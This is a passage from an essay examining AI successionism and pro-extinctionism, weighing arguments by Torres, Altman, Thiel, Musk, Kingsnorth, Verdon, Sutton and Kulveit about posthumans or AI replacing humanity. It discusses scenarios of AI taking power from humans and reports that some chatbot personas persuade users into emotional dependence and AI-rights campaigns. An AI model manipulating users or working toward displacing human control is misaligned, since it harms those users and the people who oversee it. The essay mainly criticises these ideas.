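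Brennan also accuses Torres of rejecting all technological progress, quoting their call to slow or completely halt innovation, and counters that premature babies depend on machines to live. The accusation fits Torres's earlier writing better than their July 2026 article in The Nation, which supports technologies that improve the human condition and opposes only those that would replace it with a posthuman one.

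### From coexistence to replacement

Torres divides pro-extinctionism into two steps. People create posthumans or become them, and the posthumans then replace humanity. Someone who accepts the creation of posthumans but rejects the replacement of humans holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. The replacement view accepts both. Richard Sutton, for instance, appealed to coexistence when Sigal Samuel pressed him.

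But Torres thinks that coexistence would not last, whatever its supporters intended. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Posthumans would run the world, which is what their supporters want them to do.
2. Ordinary people would then be obsolete in technology, science, economics and politics.
3. They would still use up finite resources that posthumans could put to purposes they thought better.
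4. Those in power do not keep for long what is useless and in their way.
5. Humans would therefore soon die out.

No transhumanist appears to have answered this argument directly, so the objections here are a reconstruction.

The fourth premise is doubtful because people keep many things that are useless and in the way. They protect pandas and medieval churches, and they look after relatives who have retired. But they have also exterminated many species, often without meaning to, so the outcome depends on what the posthumans care about.

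That in turn depends on how they came to exist. A woman who uploaded her mind might have a brother who had not, and she would presumably object if someone demolished his house to build a data centre. An AI that a company built from scratch would have no human relatives. Torres's argument is therefore stronger against AI successionists than against the people Torres says the public overlooks. This difference would shrink over time, because in ten thousand years nobody would have a human brother, and posthumans who devoted no resources to humans might by then have grown faster than those who did.

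Keeping humans alive would also take few resources in the future that Torres describes. TESCREALists hope to surround stars with Dyson swarms, huge fleets of solar collectors. The Earth catches less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so posthumans who collected the rest could leave the whole planet alone and lose almost nothing. This would not make people safe. Until a swarm existed, posthumans and humans would want the same land and power stations. In the long run, humans would have less to fear from scarcity than from indifference, like that of builders who pave over anthills they could easily have gone round.

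Torres says that our species would "obviously" die out if posthumans ruled the world. The argument supports a weaker conclusion, that humans would survive only as long as their rulers wanted them to. That would still be bad, and it's close to what Anthony Aguirre fears from AI that nobody can control.

### Does a forecast show a wish?

Even if Torres's forecast that posthumans would finish off humanity were certain, it would not show that people who hope for coexistence want humanity to die out. A minister who raises the speed limit does not want more people to die on the roads. If she hasn't thought about the deaths, she is careless, and if she knows that more people will die and goes ahead, she has accepted their deaths. Likewise, people who want to create posthumans have accepted extinction only if they share Torres's forecast. Torres could fairly group those people with the successionists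 who call extinction acceptable.

Torres separates the coexistence view from pro-extinctionism in theory, but their examples blur the two. One example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that medical progress might let people radically modify their biology, and that uploaded minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though with risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. They include him because they think his hopes would lead to that outcome, but even if Torres is right, this doesn't show that he wants it.

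Torres also counts Scott Alexander as a pro-extinctionist. Torres reports that Alexander, in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, wrote that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would consign people to "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Alexander prefers what he calls "Plan A", from a document called "AI 2040", which would give scientists time to make AI safe. In Torres's summary, the plan ends with people willingly handing all power to virtuous AIs. Ruxandra Teslo would call that a handover and object to it, although people survive in it.

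The evidence about Yudkowsky is better. Torres quotes him as saying that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about one another and have fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off". He accepts extinction explicitly there, so this reading doesn't depend on a forecast. But he accepts it only under a very demanding condition, and for the sake of superintelligences. At least here, he sounds more like a conditional AI successionist than someone who favors human replacement without being a successionist.

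### How bad would extinction be?

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, a peer-reviewed article in the Canadian Journal of Bioethics, Torres (2025) separates "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short, but people disagree about whether the state itself would be bad.

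On an *equivalence view*, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that causes it. If nobody suffers or dies early, nothing bad has happened, because no one is left to miss humanity.

On a *further-loss view*, the state of extinction is bad too, because it means losing art, science and all the people who might have lived. Some longtermists put the number of possible future people at 10⁵⁸ or more, nearly all of them digital. Derek Parfit held that the difference between 99 per cent of humanity dying and everyone dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying. Peter Singer and two co-authors wrote in 2013 that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, not the billions of painful deaths.

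On a *pro-extinctionist view*, it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue existing. Some people hold this view because life contains so much suffering, and others because of the harm humans do to the rest of nature. Most of them reject killing as a way to bring about extinction.

Torres applies these views to several ways a superintelligence might end the species. It might attack with drones and engineered diseases, or persuade everyone that having children is wrong, so that humanity died out over 120 years.

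| View | The AI kills everyone violently | The AI persuades everyone to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad, if people chose freely |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and the loss of the future may be much the worse part | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Very bad while it happens, but better once it is over | Good |

A third possibility is that the AI kills everyone instantly and painlessly. Equivalence theorists could disagree about this case, since philosophers dispute whether death can harm the person who dies.

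Torres describes themself as an equivalence theorist, "with some qualifications". They believe extinction by violence would be unimaginably terrible, in part because people who knew everyone was about to die would feel a despair that survivors of ordinary disasters do not. They are not a pro-extinctionist, but they have some sympathy with the arguments for pro-extinctionism and with a further-loss view they call humanism.

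This position limits what Torres can say against a peaceful replacement. In Derek Shiller's proposal, each generation freely has fewer children until none are left. Torres accurately calls Shiller a pro-extinctionist, but on an equivalence view the outcome Shiller wants would not be bad if people chose it and did not suffer. Torres's best objection to replacement is therefore that people have not agreed to it. They write that approximately 8.3 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want posthumans to take over. The figure is rhetorical, but the Future of Life Institute's American survey also found very little enthusiasm for racing ahead. If everyone did agree, Torres would have to draw on their own sympathy with humanism to object.

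### Who counts as human?

Torres's journal article describes transhumanists and longtermists mainly as further-loss theorists, who think that human extinction would be a catastrophe, while Torres's journalism describes the same people as pro-extinctionists. Both descriptions can be correct because "human" has more than one meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", so by his definition humanity would still exist even if an AI killed every person on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading longtermists, use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones.

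Torres calls the end of our species "terminal extinction" and its end without successors "final extinction". Torres argues that when pro-extinctionists promise to prevent human extinction, they mean only the final kind, and calls this a linguistic trick. "Trick" seems too strong, because the pro-extinctionists state their definitions openly in print. But someone who donated to prevent human extinction would have reason to feel cheated on learning that the phrase allowed for the disappearance of all human beings.

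Torres also exaggerates when they write that, to these people, the end of our species "wouldn't matter one bit" once posthumans exist. In their own journal article, Torres acknowledges that someone who accepts the broad definition could still call the deaths of eight billion people a horrible catastrophe.

### Eugenics and choice

In a 2024 paper on TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres trace the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. In a 2025 essay, Torres argues that while the old eugenicists wanted some human groups to dominate others, transhumanists want to create a new species that would dominate everyone. Torres uses "digital eugenics", a term borrowed from Max Tegmark, for plans that would also do away with biology.

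An idea's ancestry does not show that it is wrong, so the comparison between transhumanism and eugenics has to rest on what the two movements have in common. Governments that adopted eugenics sterilised people against their will. Transhumanists say they want people to choose for themselves, and the Transhumanist Declaration, which an international group first drafted in 1998, defends the right of individuals to enhance themselves if they wish. Torres, in summarising the TESCREAL plan, also writes of transforming "those who want to be transformed".

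But eugenicists also ranked lives, and here the resemblance is closer. According to Torres, Yudkowsky likened keeping biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. People can hold such a view without coercing anyone, though it might affect how they treat those who decline to become posthuman.

Declining to upgrade might also be difficult. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has said that anyone who refuses "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Aguirre's chief executive could also have refused an AI adviser, but she would have lost her company. Torres also foresees the opposite problem, that billionaires who own the computers will not let poor people in. Supporters who defend transhumanism as a matter of choice would have to explain how people who refuse or cannot pay would live decently afterwards.

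Some people favour merging with machines because they want humans to stay in charge. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that people may need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their collective grasp on the world. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes a similar purpose for brain-computer interfaces, which are supposed to increase people's ability and agency, though OpenAI has an interest in praising its own investment. Someone who believes this sees merging as a defence against replacement, whereas Torres's label implies the opposite motive.

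### Would an upload be you?

Torres could reply that the motive makes no difference if the merged beings are not the people who merged. Torres argues that an uploaded mind would be somebody else. Anyone could copy the program and run one version in France and another in China. If both were you, you would be in two places at once, and if one died, you would be alive and dead at the same time. Torres concludes that uploading cannot move a self into a computer, because uploads can be duplicated and selves cannot. They also quote the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading an expensive form of suicide.

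The argument shows that two copies cannot both be you, but it does not quite show that a single copy could not be you. An amoeba can divide, but until it does there is only one amoeba. Parfit also thought that strict identity might not be what matters in survival. On his view, a person might reasonably be content to know that someone with her memories and character would carry on.

A simpler case gives Torres more support. Suppose a scanner copies a woman's brain without damaging it, and she wakes to see her upload talking on a screen. If the technicians then offered to kill her, saying she was safe inside the computer, she would be wise to refuse.

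If Torres is right about uploading, it resembles AI successionism more than its supporters think, because new beings with human memories would replace the people who uploaded. But someone who uploads himself expecting to wake up as software would be mistaken about his own survival, and he would not have decided that he or anyone else should die.

Enhancing a living body does not raise the same problem. If people changed gradually over centuries until biologists no longer classed them as *Homo sapiens*, the species would have ended without any extra deaths. Torres calls this extinction too, but by their own equivalence view, it would be harmless if everyone had wanted it.

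### Altman, Thiel and Musk in their own words

Torres's Truthdig article *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* claims that the head of OpenAI "thinks human extinction is a best-case scenario". But in *The Merge*, Altman used the phrase "probably our best-case scenario" to describe a merger. He wrote in 2017 that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a branch of the evolutionary tree, or work out what a successful merge looks like. He hopes a merge would prevent that fading away. He also defined merging so loosely that it might mean putting electrodes in the brain or just becoming close friends with a chatbot, and such a friendship would not cause human extinction.

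Torres answers that Altman has something more radical in mind. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge would be to upload our brains, and that he would love it. Like his arrangement with Nectome, this is good evidence that he wants to become a posthuman himself, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else. Altman also said in 2016 that without a merge there would be conflict, in which either people would enslave the AI or it would enslave them. Torres concludes that "by Altman's own account" anyone who does not merge will be enslaved and then eliminated. But Altman was comparing a world with a merge to a world without one, and he allowed that people might win the conflict. He did not say what would happen to individuals who declined to merge, though he should have, given how confident he was that superhuman AI was coming.

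His May 2026 post promises tools to "augment and elevate people". A transhumanist could write that sincerely, so it does not contradict the earlier essay as plainly as Torres suggests. It also doesn't reassure people who don't want to be augmented.

Thiel's best-known statement on the subject came in 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, saying "Uh", then that he didn't know, and then that the question had many others implicit in it. When Douthat asked more directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

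Thiel's pause is poor evidence of his view, because he may have been reluctant to say yes or may have wondered whether immortal people with new bodies would count as the human race, an ambiguity Torres has written about. His later remarks fit the second reading somewhat better. He also told Douthat that he would rather have his body than a program that simulated him, so he and Torres more or less agree on uploading. The introduction to *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (Torres 2025) nevertheless names Thiel among tech leaders whose worldview has *digital* posthumans replacing people, though Torres had described him more accurately four months earlier.

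Elon Musk's post of 5 October 2026 uses the same bootloader metaphor as Altman. Altman had treated being a bootloader as the fate to avoid, but Musk wrote of one that succeeds by spreading superintelligence to the stars. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller took this to mean that Musk sees humanity as only a bootloader. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which Musk had sued, read it as a claim that people are building a successor species.

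Musk goes further in the post than Altman or Thiel did, because he counts the spread of superintelligence as humanity's success and mentions no other. He still does not say that people should disappear, and the bootloader comparison does not imply it, since a real bootloader stays on the computer and runs again at the next startup. The superintelligence is presumably AI, so if Musk did want humanity to give way to it, he would be an AI successionist, not one of the pro-extinctionists whom Torres thinks the term conceals.

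## Is successionism a religion, and would that count against it?

Elon Musk describes humanity as a bootloader, a program that exists to start another program. This gives people a purpose outside themselves in a story about the whole universe, much as religions do. Guillaume Verdon welcomes the comparison to religion and calls effective accelerationism a "meta-religion". Two critics use the comparison against successionism. Paul Kingsnorth, an Orthodox Christian, thinks people are worshipping a false god. Sigal Samuel makes a secular argument that successionists have inherited a religious story.

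### Kingsnorth's Machine

Kingsnorth has warned for more than twenty years about where technology is taking civilisation. *Against the Machine* (2025) collects essays from a newsletter he began in 2021, the year he published an account of his conversion to Orthodoxy. In *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, a review in The New Atlantis, Charles Carman traces the book to that conversion and to the Covid pandemic, when Kingsnorth thought he saw governments reduce social life to numbers and punish anyone who questioned them.

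Kingsnorth defines "the Machine" as "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance", rather than as any particular device or all devices together. In his account, when enough people act on their wish to control the world, they produce states, markets and technologies that end up controlling them. He draws on Lewis Mumford, an American historian who thought the first great machine was the army of labourers that built the Egyptian pyramids.

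Kingsnorth traces the Machine's modern growth from the enclosure of English land to AI. Villagers had shared rights to graze animals and gather firewood on common land until landowners fenced it off. Parliament passed more than 5,200 acts for this purpose between 1604 and 1914, covering about a fifth of England. Families that lost their grazing needed wages to buy what they had once produced, and they often had to move to towns to earn them. Farms grew more food, but these families now depended on employers and shopkeepers they had little influence over. AI could make people dependent in the same way for their thinking. Someone who lets a program write his letters, plan his week and keep him company will find all of it easier, but eventually he won't be able to manage without the firm that owns the program.

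Kingsnorth writes that computers, and AI in particular, are "a body whose mind is in the process of developing". He thinks that people staring at their screens are paying attention to someone as well as something. This is why he connects AI with the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world and persuades people to worship him in God's place. Kingsnorth believes that modern people began to worship the Machine when they gave up Christianity, and that AI is now giving the Machine a mind.

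Kingsnorth's remedy is a way of life based on tradition, prayer, and loyalty to a particular place and people. He calls it "reactionary radicalism", a term he takes from the sociologist Craig Calhoun, who studied English artisans of the early Industrial Revolution. Those artisans were reactionary because they wanted to keep their trades and villages, and radical because they could do so only if the new economy gave way. Kingsnorth admits that his remedy is inefficient: "The moral economy rarely makes rational sense. But it makes human sense".

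Kingsnorth has little hope of stopping the Machine altogether. In a passage that Carman quotes, he lies awake imagining a glowing web of cables and data centres, and sees that "none of us can stop it from evolving into whatever it is becoming". Richard Sutton more or less shares this forecast, though he celebrates the outcome that Kingsnorth mourns. If Anthony Aguirre is right that treaties and limits on computation could work, Kingsnorth's despair is premature. It could even do harm by leading some of the people who care most about the problem to retreat to village life instead of lobbying their representatives.

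### What depends on his theology?

A non-Christian can accept much of this. Enclosure did make many people dependent, and Aguirre describes something similar when his chief executive gradually loses control of her company through a series of sensible decisions. People do not need to believe in God to accept that humans tend to seek control and can become trapped in what they build to get it, or to agree with the recommendation to keep up skills, friendships and local institutions that would survive if a technology company shut down.

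Two of Kingsnorth's claims depend on his theology: that a malevolent being is at work behind the screens, and that people owe their worship to God instead. An atheist could treat the Antichrist as a metaphor for something people made and then began to obey. This metaphor is useful, but it leaves out part of what Kingsnorth means.

The right response depends on which reading is correct. If the danger is dependence, people could reduce it by owning their own systems, keeping them weak or using them less, and Aguirre's Tool AI might be acceptable. If the danger is a spirit, a safe and well-regulated AI could be the most dangerous kind, because it would attract the most devotion. The spiritual reading is also very hard to test, and someone who does not already share Kingsnorth's faith has no way to find out whether he is mistaken. Christian tradition describes the Antichrist as a deceiver whose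 works look good, so a believer could see even a cure for cancer as part of the deception.

Carman's objections apply to the secular reading too. Kingsnorth sees the Machine in so many things, from the serpent in Eden and the theology of Augustine and Thomas Aquinas to cities, capitalism and liberalism, that Carman calls his claims too vague to be either correct or incorrect. If ambition and a wish for control are signs of the Machine, almost everyone belongs to it. This breadth also weakens the argument about AI, because if AI is the latest example of something that began with the first cities, it is hard to say why people should refuse AI but keep the plough.

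He also complains that Kingsnorth never makes clear what is wrong with reason. Kingsnorth wants people to be "reasonable rather than rational" but does not explain the difference. He relies on Iain McGilchrist, whose *The Master and His Emissary* argues that the modern West has overused the analytical left half of the brain and neglected the intuitive right half. But McGilchrist credits the left half with helping to achieve "nothing less than civilisation itself", and passionately opposes anyone who wants to abandon clarity and precision. The New Atlantis reviewer wishes Kingsnorth had admitted that he and McGilchrist disagree.

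Carman nevertheless thinks Kingsnorth may be right. He compares the situation to a slow poisoning, in which the victim becomes certain only when it is too late, and concludes that people may have to act before they are sure. But a woman who suspects her husband of poisoning her can at least stop eating his cooking. Kingsnorth sees harm in nearly every part of modern life, so his theory is little help to readers deciding which parts to give up first.

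### From monks to the Singularity

In her article for Vox, Samuel traces a history that does not depend on the Antichrist, from medieval monks through Giovanni Pico della Mirandola and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to Ray Kurzweil.

Many medieval Christians thought that Adam had been made in God's likeness and lost much of it in the Fall. Some monks came to see crafts and inventions as a way to recover part of that likeness, which gave technology a role in salvation. Pico, a young Italian nobleman, went further in his *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), where God tells Adam that he has no fixed nature and may sink to the level of the beasts or rise to that of the angels. Teilhard, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955, combined this hope with evolution. He thought that matter had produced life, that life had produced thought, and that human minds would eventually converge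 at the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. When an interviewer asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." He expects people to merge with AI in a technological Singularity around 2045, after which intelligence will spread until the universe "wakes up".

Successionism keeps religious vocabulary as well as a religious plot. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as children "built in our image and likeness", adapting a phrase from the first chapter of Genesis to put people in the role of God.

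Whether this makes successionism a religion depends on the definition. The Victorian anthropologist E. B. Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings, and neither Sutton nor Verdon asks anyone to believe in those. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that a religion unites people into a moral community through beliefs and practices about sacred things. Successionists treat consciousness or intelligence as something like sacred, but they have hardly any practices. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Verdon whether e/acc was a cult, Verdon said that its members talk about thermodynamics as their god and sometimes do "cult-like things", but have no ceremonies or robes. He also said that part of the fun is leaving people unsure whether the movement is serious, and that anyone may leave it or start a rival version (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). E/acc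 therefore meets Durkheim's definition in part at most.

Even if successionism were fully a religion, that would not count much against it. Kingsnorth, as a Christian, can object only to which religion successionists have chosen. Secular critics have a similar difficulty, because the belief that every human life has great worth also owes a lot to Genesis. Humanists and successionists share an ancestor in Pico's speech, one of the best-known texts of Renaissance humanism. If Christian ancestry discredited the belief that machines should inherit the universe, it would also discredit much of the case for human rights.

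Samuel's history is more useful for finding gaps in the successionists' argument. A story in which the universe leads up to AI, and people ought to help bring it about, requires at least five assumptions.

1. The universe develops in a direction.
2. That direction is towards greater intelligence.
3. What comes later in this direction is better than what came before.
4. Human beings matter as a stage on the way more than for their own sake.
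5. People therefore ought to help the next stage along, or at least not obstruct it.

The first two are claims of fact, which scientists can investigate, but the third is not. David Hume pointed out in 1740 that writers on morals often describe how things are and then, without explanation, begin to say how they ought to be. Teilhard could explain this step because he believed that a good God had intended the direction of evolution. Someone who accepts that direction without believing in God needs another reason to think that what comes later is better.

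### Verdon's entropy argument

Verdon bases his scientific claims on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Entropy roughly measures how far energy has spread out, and it never falls in a closed system. Free energy is energy concentrated enough to do something useful, such as sunlight, petrol or food. Living things take in free energy and give off heat, so they increase the entropy around them. Verdon describes life as "a sort of fire that seeks out free energy in the universe".

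Verdon and his anonymous co-founder, who goes by Bayeslord, set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). It starts from the work of the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by a steady source of energy may rearrange itself in ways that absorb and release more of that energy, a process he calls dissipative adaptation. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy. In his account, this tendency produced life, because organisms that copy themselves use more energy; intelligence, because it helps organisms find energy; and capitalism, because it directs resources to whatever makes a civilisation grow. AI would continue the series. Verdon and Bayeslord write that intelligence will have to leave biological bodies to reach the stars, where most of the free energy is.

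*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the physics, remarks that the idea has proved "somewhat memetically sticky". It sounds as if it follows from an equation, and an equation does lie behind it. In its simplest form, the fluctuation theorem that Verdon cites says that

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the entropy that a process produces and k is a constant of nature. If a microscopic process produces entropy of 10k, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely to happen than its exact reverse. For something as large as a breaking glass the ratio is beyond imagining, which is why nobody has seen the pieces leap back onto the table.

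But the equation compares a process only with its own reversal. It doesn't show that the higher-entropy of two different futures is more likely, because that also depends on how easily matter can reach each one. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature, yet diamonds have lasted for billions of years because their atoms have no easy way to rearrange into graphite. Sunlight has fallen on Venus, Earth and Mars for more than four billion years, and as far as anyone knows only Earth has produced life. Even on Earth, bacteria have flourished without brains for most of that time. Physics allows intelligence and may sometimes make it more likely, but that falls far short of a law that the universe must become more intelligent.

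Verdon partly concedes the point. He told Fridman that his claim is statistical and that civilisation is not "on stiff rails". He founded the movement because he thought pessimism would make a worse future more likely and optimism a better one. He also compares his prediction to the law of gravity, but a prediction that comes true only if enough people believe it is very different from such a law.

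Even if he is right about the physics, he moves from fact to duty in a single sentence, telling Fridman that "that process is good and we should keep it going". He calls this the core thesis. His reason is that people have a responsibility to extend life beyond the Earth because this is "the process that brought us here". But that process also included famine, smallpox and the extinction of most species that have ever lived. A woman whose grandparents met in a prisoner-of-war camp exists because of the war, but she has no duty to start another.

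A reader made a similar objection beneath the notes, describing a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that she die and release her nitrogen and phosphorus for younger organisms. Verdon could fairly reply that his view favours saving the mother, who is far better at finding energy than the soil is. The tumour is a harder case because it captures free energy and grows at her expense, so a doctor who simply followed the direction of growth would let it grow. Verdon could answer that the tumour soon kills its host and stops growing, so it loses in the long run. This is a sound thermodynamic reason to save her, but most people would want the doctor to save her for her own sake.

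Verdon prefers energy to happiness as a measure of progress because it is objective and "cannot be gamed". But anyone could raise energy use by burning gas in an empty desert. The rate at which a thing turns free energy into heat is also a poor measure of its worth. A resting person gives off one to two watts per kilogram, and a campfire gives off hundreds of times as much.

He might say that he cares about energy only because conscious beings will use it. The notes do mention "the light of consciousness", and they tell readers not to worry about intelligent machines that feel nothing, because conscious ones would have the evolutionary advantage. But this is a guess, and the notes only "posit" that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain level. If the guess is wrong, an unconscious civilisation that captured the energy of every star would succeed completely by his chosen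 measure, even though it lacked the consciousness he seems to care about.

Another argument in the notes is that if every species had feared the new species that might evolve from it, human intelligence would never have appeared. This is true, but an ape that had prevented human evolution would not have harmed any humans, because none would ever have existed. We can be glad we exist without concluding that every species has a duty to make way for a more intelligent one.

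Kingsnorth and Verdon seem to describe nearly the same thing. Each man sees one process behind ancient history, modern markets and AI, and believes that it is acquiring a mind. Verdon told Fridman that e/acc's goal is for "the human techno-capital memetic machine to become self-aware", and Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes his boast that "we're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Kingsnorth could use both statements as evidence. The two men disagree about whether to welcome this process, and measuring entropy could not settle that disagreement.

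### Sutton's cosmic ages

Sutton's version has no equations. His four great stages of the universe end with designed intelligence, which its makers can understand. He repeated the idea in a talk in Los Angeles. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggests viewing AI as an "inevitable next big step" for the universe, and then says how people should treat it "in which case".

Sutton's whole argument depends on the words "in which case". They are reasonable only if each age of the universe is better than the last, and Sutton creates that impression by ending the list at a flattering point. Astronomers expect the last stars to burn out in about a hundred trillion years, leaving a dark universe of cold remnants and black holes. That will also be a major stage in cosmic history, and as far as anyone can tell it is more certain than AI succession, but nobody thinks people should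 be proud of it or hurry it along.

Sutton would presumably answer that design matters because people have always wanted to know how minds work, and because a universe in which some minds can understand and improve themselves is better than one in which none can. Many people would agree, at least up to a point. But this is an ordinary claim about the value of knowledge, and it would be just as strong if the universe had no ages. It also gives people a reason to understand minds but no reason to be replaced by them. A neuroscientist who worked out how the brain produces thought would satisfy Sutton's curiosity without building anything.

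In his abstract, Sutton also makes an argument that does not rely on cosmic history. He says that the politics of AI resembles the politics of people, and that in both we should seek decentralised cooperation and avoid central control based on fear. Liberals have made a strong case for this among human beings, who suffer under tyrants and can usually be trusted to run their own lives. To extend this case to AIs, Sutton has to show that they have lives of their own to run, and that they would cooperate with people once they no longer needed to.

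### Kulveit on why the idea spreads

If these arguments have such a large gap in them, why do intelligent people find them convincing? *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers an answer. Its author, Jan Kulveit, treats ideas as things that compete for space in people's minds, and asks which features help them to win. (A "meme", in this older sense, is any idea that passes from person to person.)

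He relies on the theory of predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Clashing beliefs also produce a kind of error, which people feel as discomfort, or cognitive dissonance. An idea that removes this discomfort has an advantage over its rivals, whether or not it is true.

Kulveit thinks that people feel more tension between their beliefs, feelings and work as AGI gets closer, and that those who work nearest to it feel the most. For example, a researcher who is trying to make AI more capable might know the argument that people would struggle to control minds far more powerful than their own. She also believes that she is a good person, so she has to justify her work to herself. She is sad that her talents, and everybody else's, may soon be useless, and she dreads the possibility that everyone will die. But she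 doesn't want history to remember her as someone who resisted the inevitable, and everything she learned at school suggests that technology makes life better.

An AI researcher could resolve her doubts about her work, the future and her own role all at once by deciding that AI is humanity's rightful heir. Her work then becomes heroic, the future becomes good, and she is on the right side of history. Kulveit doesn't think most researchers do this. Many settle on something milder, such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI", and he calls successionism a "less common but unsurprising" result of the same pressure to resolve these doubts.

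Successionism can be assembled from ideas already in circulation. Misanthropy, and guilt about what people have done to the planet, make human extinction seem less sad. The accusation of speciesism draws on campaigns against racism. Moravec and Sutton contribute the idea that AIs are our children, and Verdon appeals to a law of nature. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* adapts a passage praising struggle and conquest by the Italian Futurist F. T. Marinetti, who helped to write the Fascist manifesto. Kulveit adds that AIs themselves may now spread such ideas. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious, or that forms a close bond with its user, benefits from persuading people that AIs deserve moral concern. But companies counteract this by training their products to seem harmless and content, so Kulveit is unsure about the overall effect.

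The account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no measurements to support it. A commenter on the essay doubts that successionists ever feel the distress that is supposed to drive them, and thinks they trust progress so completely that they have never seriously considered the downside. A remark by Moravec that Kulveit quotes fits the essay somewhat better. Moravec wrote that he was less alarmed than many people *because* he thought of future machines as our progeny, so he knew about the alarm and found the idea of kinship reassuring. But he was writing decades before anyone was close to building AGI, so pressure inside the AI companies cannot explain where the doctrine came from, though it might explain why more people now hold it.

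A simpler explanation for why successionists cluster around AI companies is that people who long to create a superior being apply for jobs there. Surveys could help to separate this explanation from Kulveit's. If Kulveit is right, researchers should become more sympathetic to successionism after they join a company, and especially after they start to take the risks seriously. If the simpler explanation is right, they should have held the view before they joined.

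### Does explaining a belief refute it?

Even a complete explanation of why people believe something can leave open whether it is true. Sigmund Freud made this point about religion in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927). He thought people believe in God because they wish for a protecting father, and he called such beliefs illusions, but he added that an illusion need not be false. For example, a girl may believe that a prince will marry her only because she wants him to, and a few such marriages have happened.

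Kulveit is careful to separate why successionist ideas might spread from whether they are true. He says at the outset that he will consider only the first question. He later says he believes the ideas are "both false and dangerous", but he puts his reasons in an appendix, apart from his account of how they might spread.

Some of those reasons are good. He observes that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then rely on the much bolder claim that whatever successors arrive by default will be good. The first claim may be right, but it does not support the second. He also warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. Some personas of ChatGPT's 4o model have already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, and later systems will be more persuasive. Aguirre is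 willing to accept a handover after a full public discussion, but if AIs took part in that discussion, people's agreement might show only how persuasive the AIs had become.

The mechanism does have some force of its own. If a person would have come to believe something whether or not it was true, her belief is no evidence for it. Nor is her colleagues' belief, if they were all under the same pressure. A newcomer to Daniel Faggella's symposium might have been impressed to find so many clever people who agreed, and Kulveit gives her a reason not to be. But he gives her no reason to ignore an argument she can examine for herself. The strength of Derek Shiller's four premises, for example, doesn't depend on his motives.

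### Mind viruses on both sides

Successionists also explain away their opponents' views. Jaron Lanier reports that some AI researchers regard loyalty to human beings as a "mind virus". Verdon speaks of a "decel mind virus complex", his term for the family of ideologies that favor slowing technology down. He told Fridman that social media algorithms had amplified pessimism, and suggested that foreign adversaries had helped, though he admitted that this idea was "more conspiratorial". He also calls e/acc itself a "memetic optimism virus", and says that its members have been engineering "high memetic fitness packets of information", meaning jokes and slogans that people will want to share.

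A founder of the movement admits that he designed its messages to spread, which supports part of Kulveit's account better than any evidence about dissonance does. The admission does not show that the messages are false, because anti-smoking campaigns also use slogans.

A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that Kulveit could have written much the same essay about the AI safety movement, and complains that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. People who warn about AI can also see themselves as heroes for saving the world, and their ideas also spread through fear, which is at least as contagious as comfort. Kulveit replied that he has somewhat similar concerns about the spread of AI pessimism, and has notes on it that he has not yet turned into an essay.

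The humanist view that human beings are especially important has an even simpler explanation. Over millions of years, creatures that cared more about their own kind than about others tended to leave more descendants, so people would feel this way whether or not the view was true. The researchers whom Lanier describes could say that evolution infected us with this feeling.

The word "virus" adds only an insult to that explanation. A virus harms its host, so anyone who calls loyalty to humans a virus first has to show that it does harm. The same goes for Kulveit's advice that people develop "antibodies" against successionism. He suggests, more practically, that people be suspicious when a surprisingly neat idea makes them the hero. This applies to everyone in the dispute, including the engineer who thinks she is bringing about the next age of the universe, the campaigner who thinks he is saving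 the human race, and the villager in Kingsnorth's book who holds out against the Machine.

Explaining where each side's beliefs come from weakens the successionist case more than the humanist one. Bernard Williams said only that human beings are important *to us*, not that their importance is a fact about the universe, so an evolutionary explanation of that attitude does not undermine it. A mother who learns why natural selection favoured maternal love has not learned that she was wrong to love her son. Verdon and Sutton, however, do make a claim about the universe, that its development is good and gives everyone a duty. If they would believe this whether or not it was true, they need some other reason to think it is.

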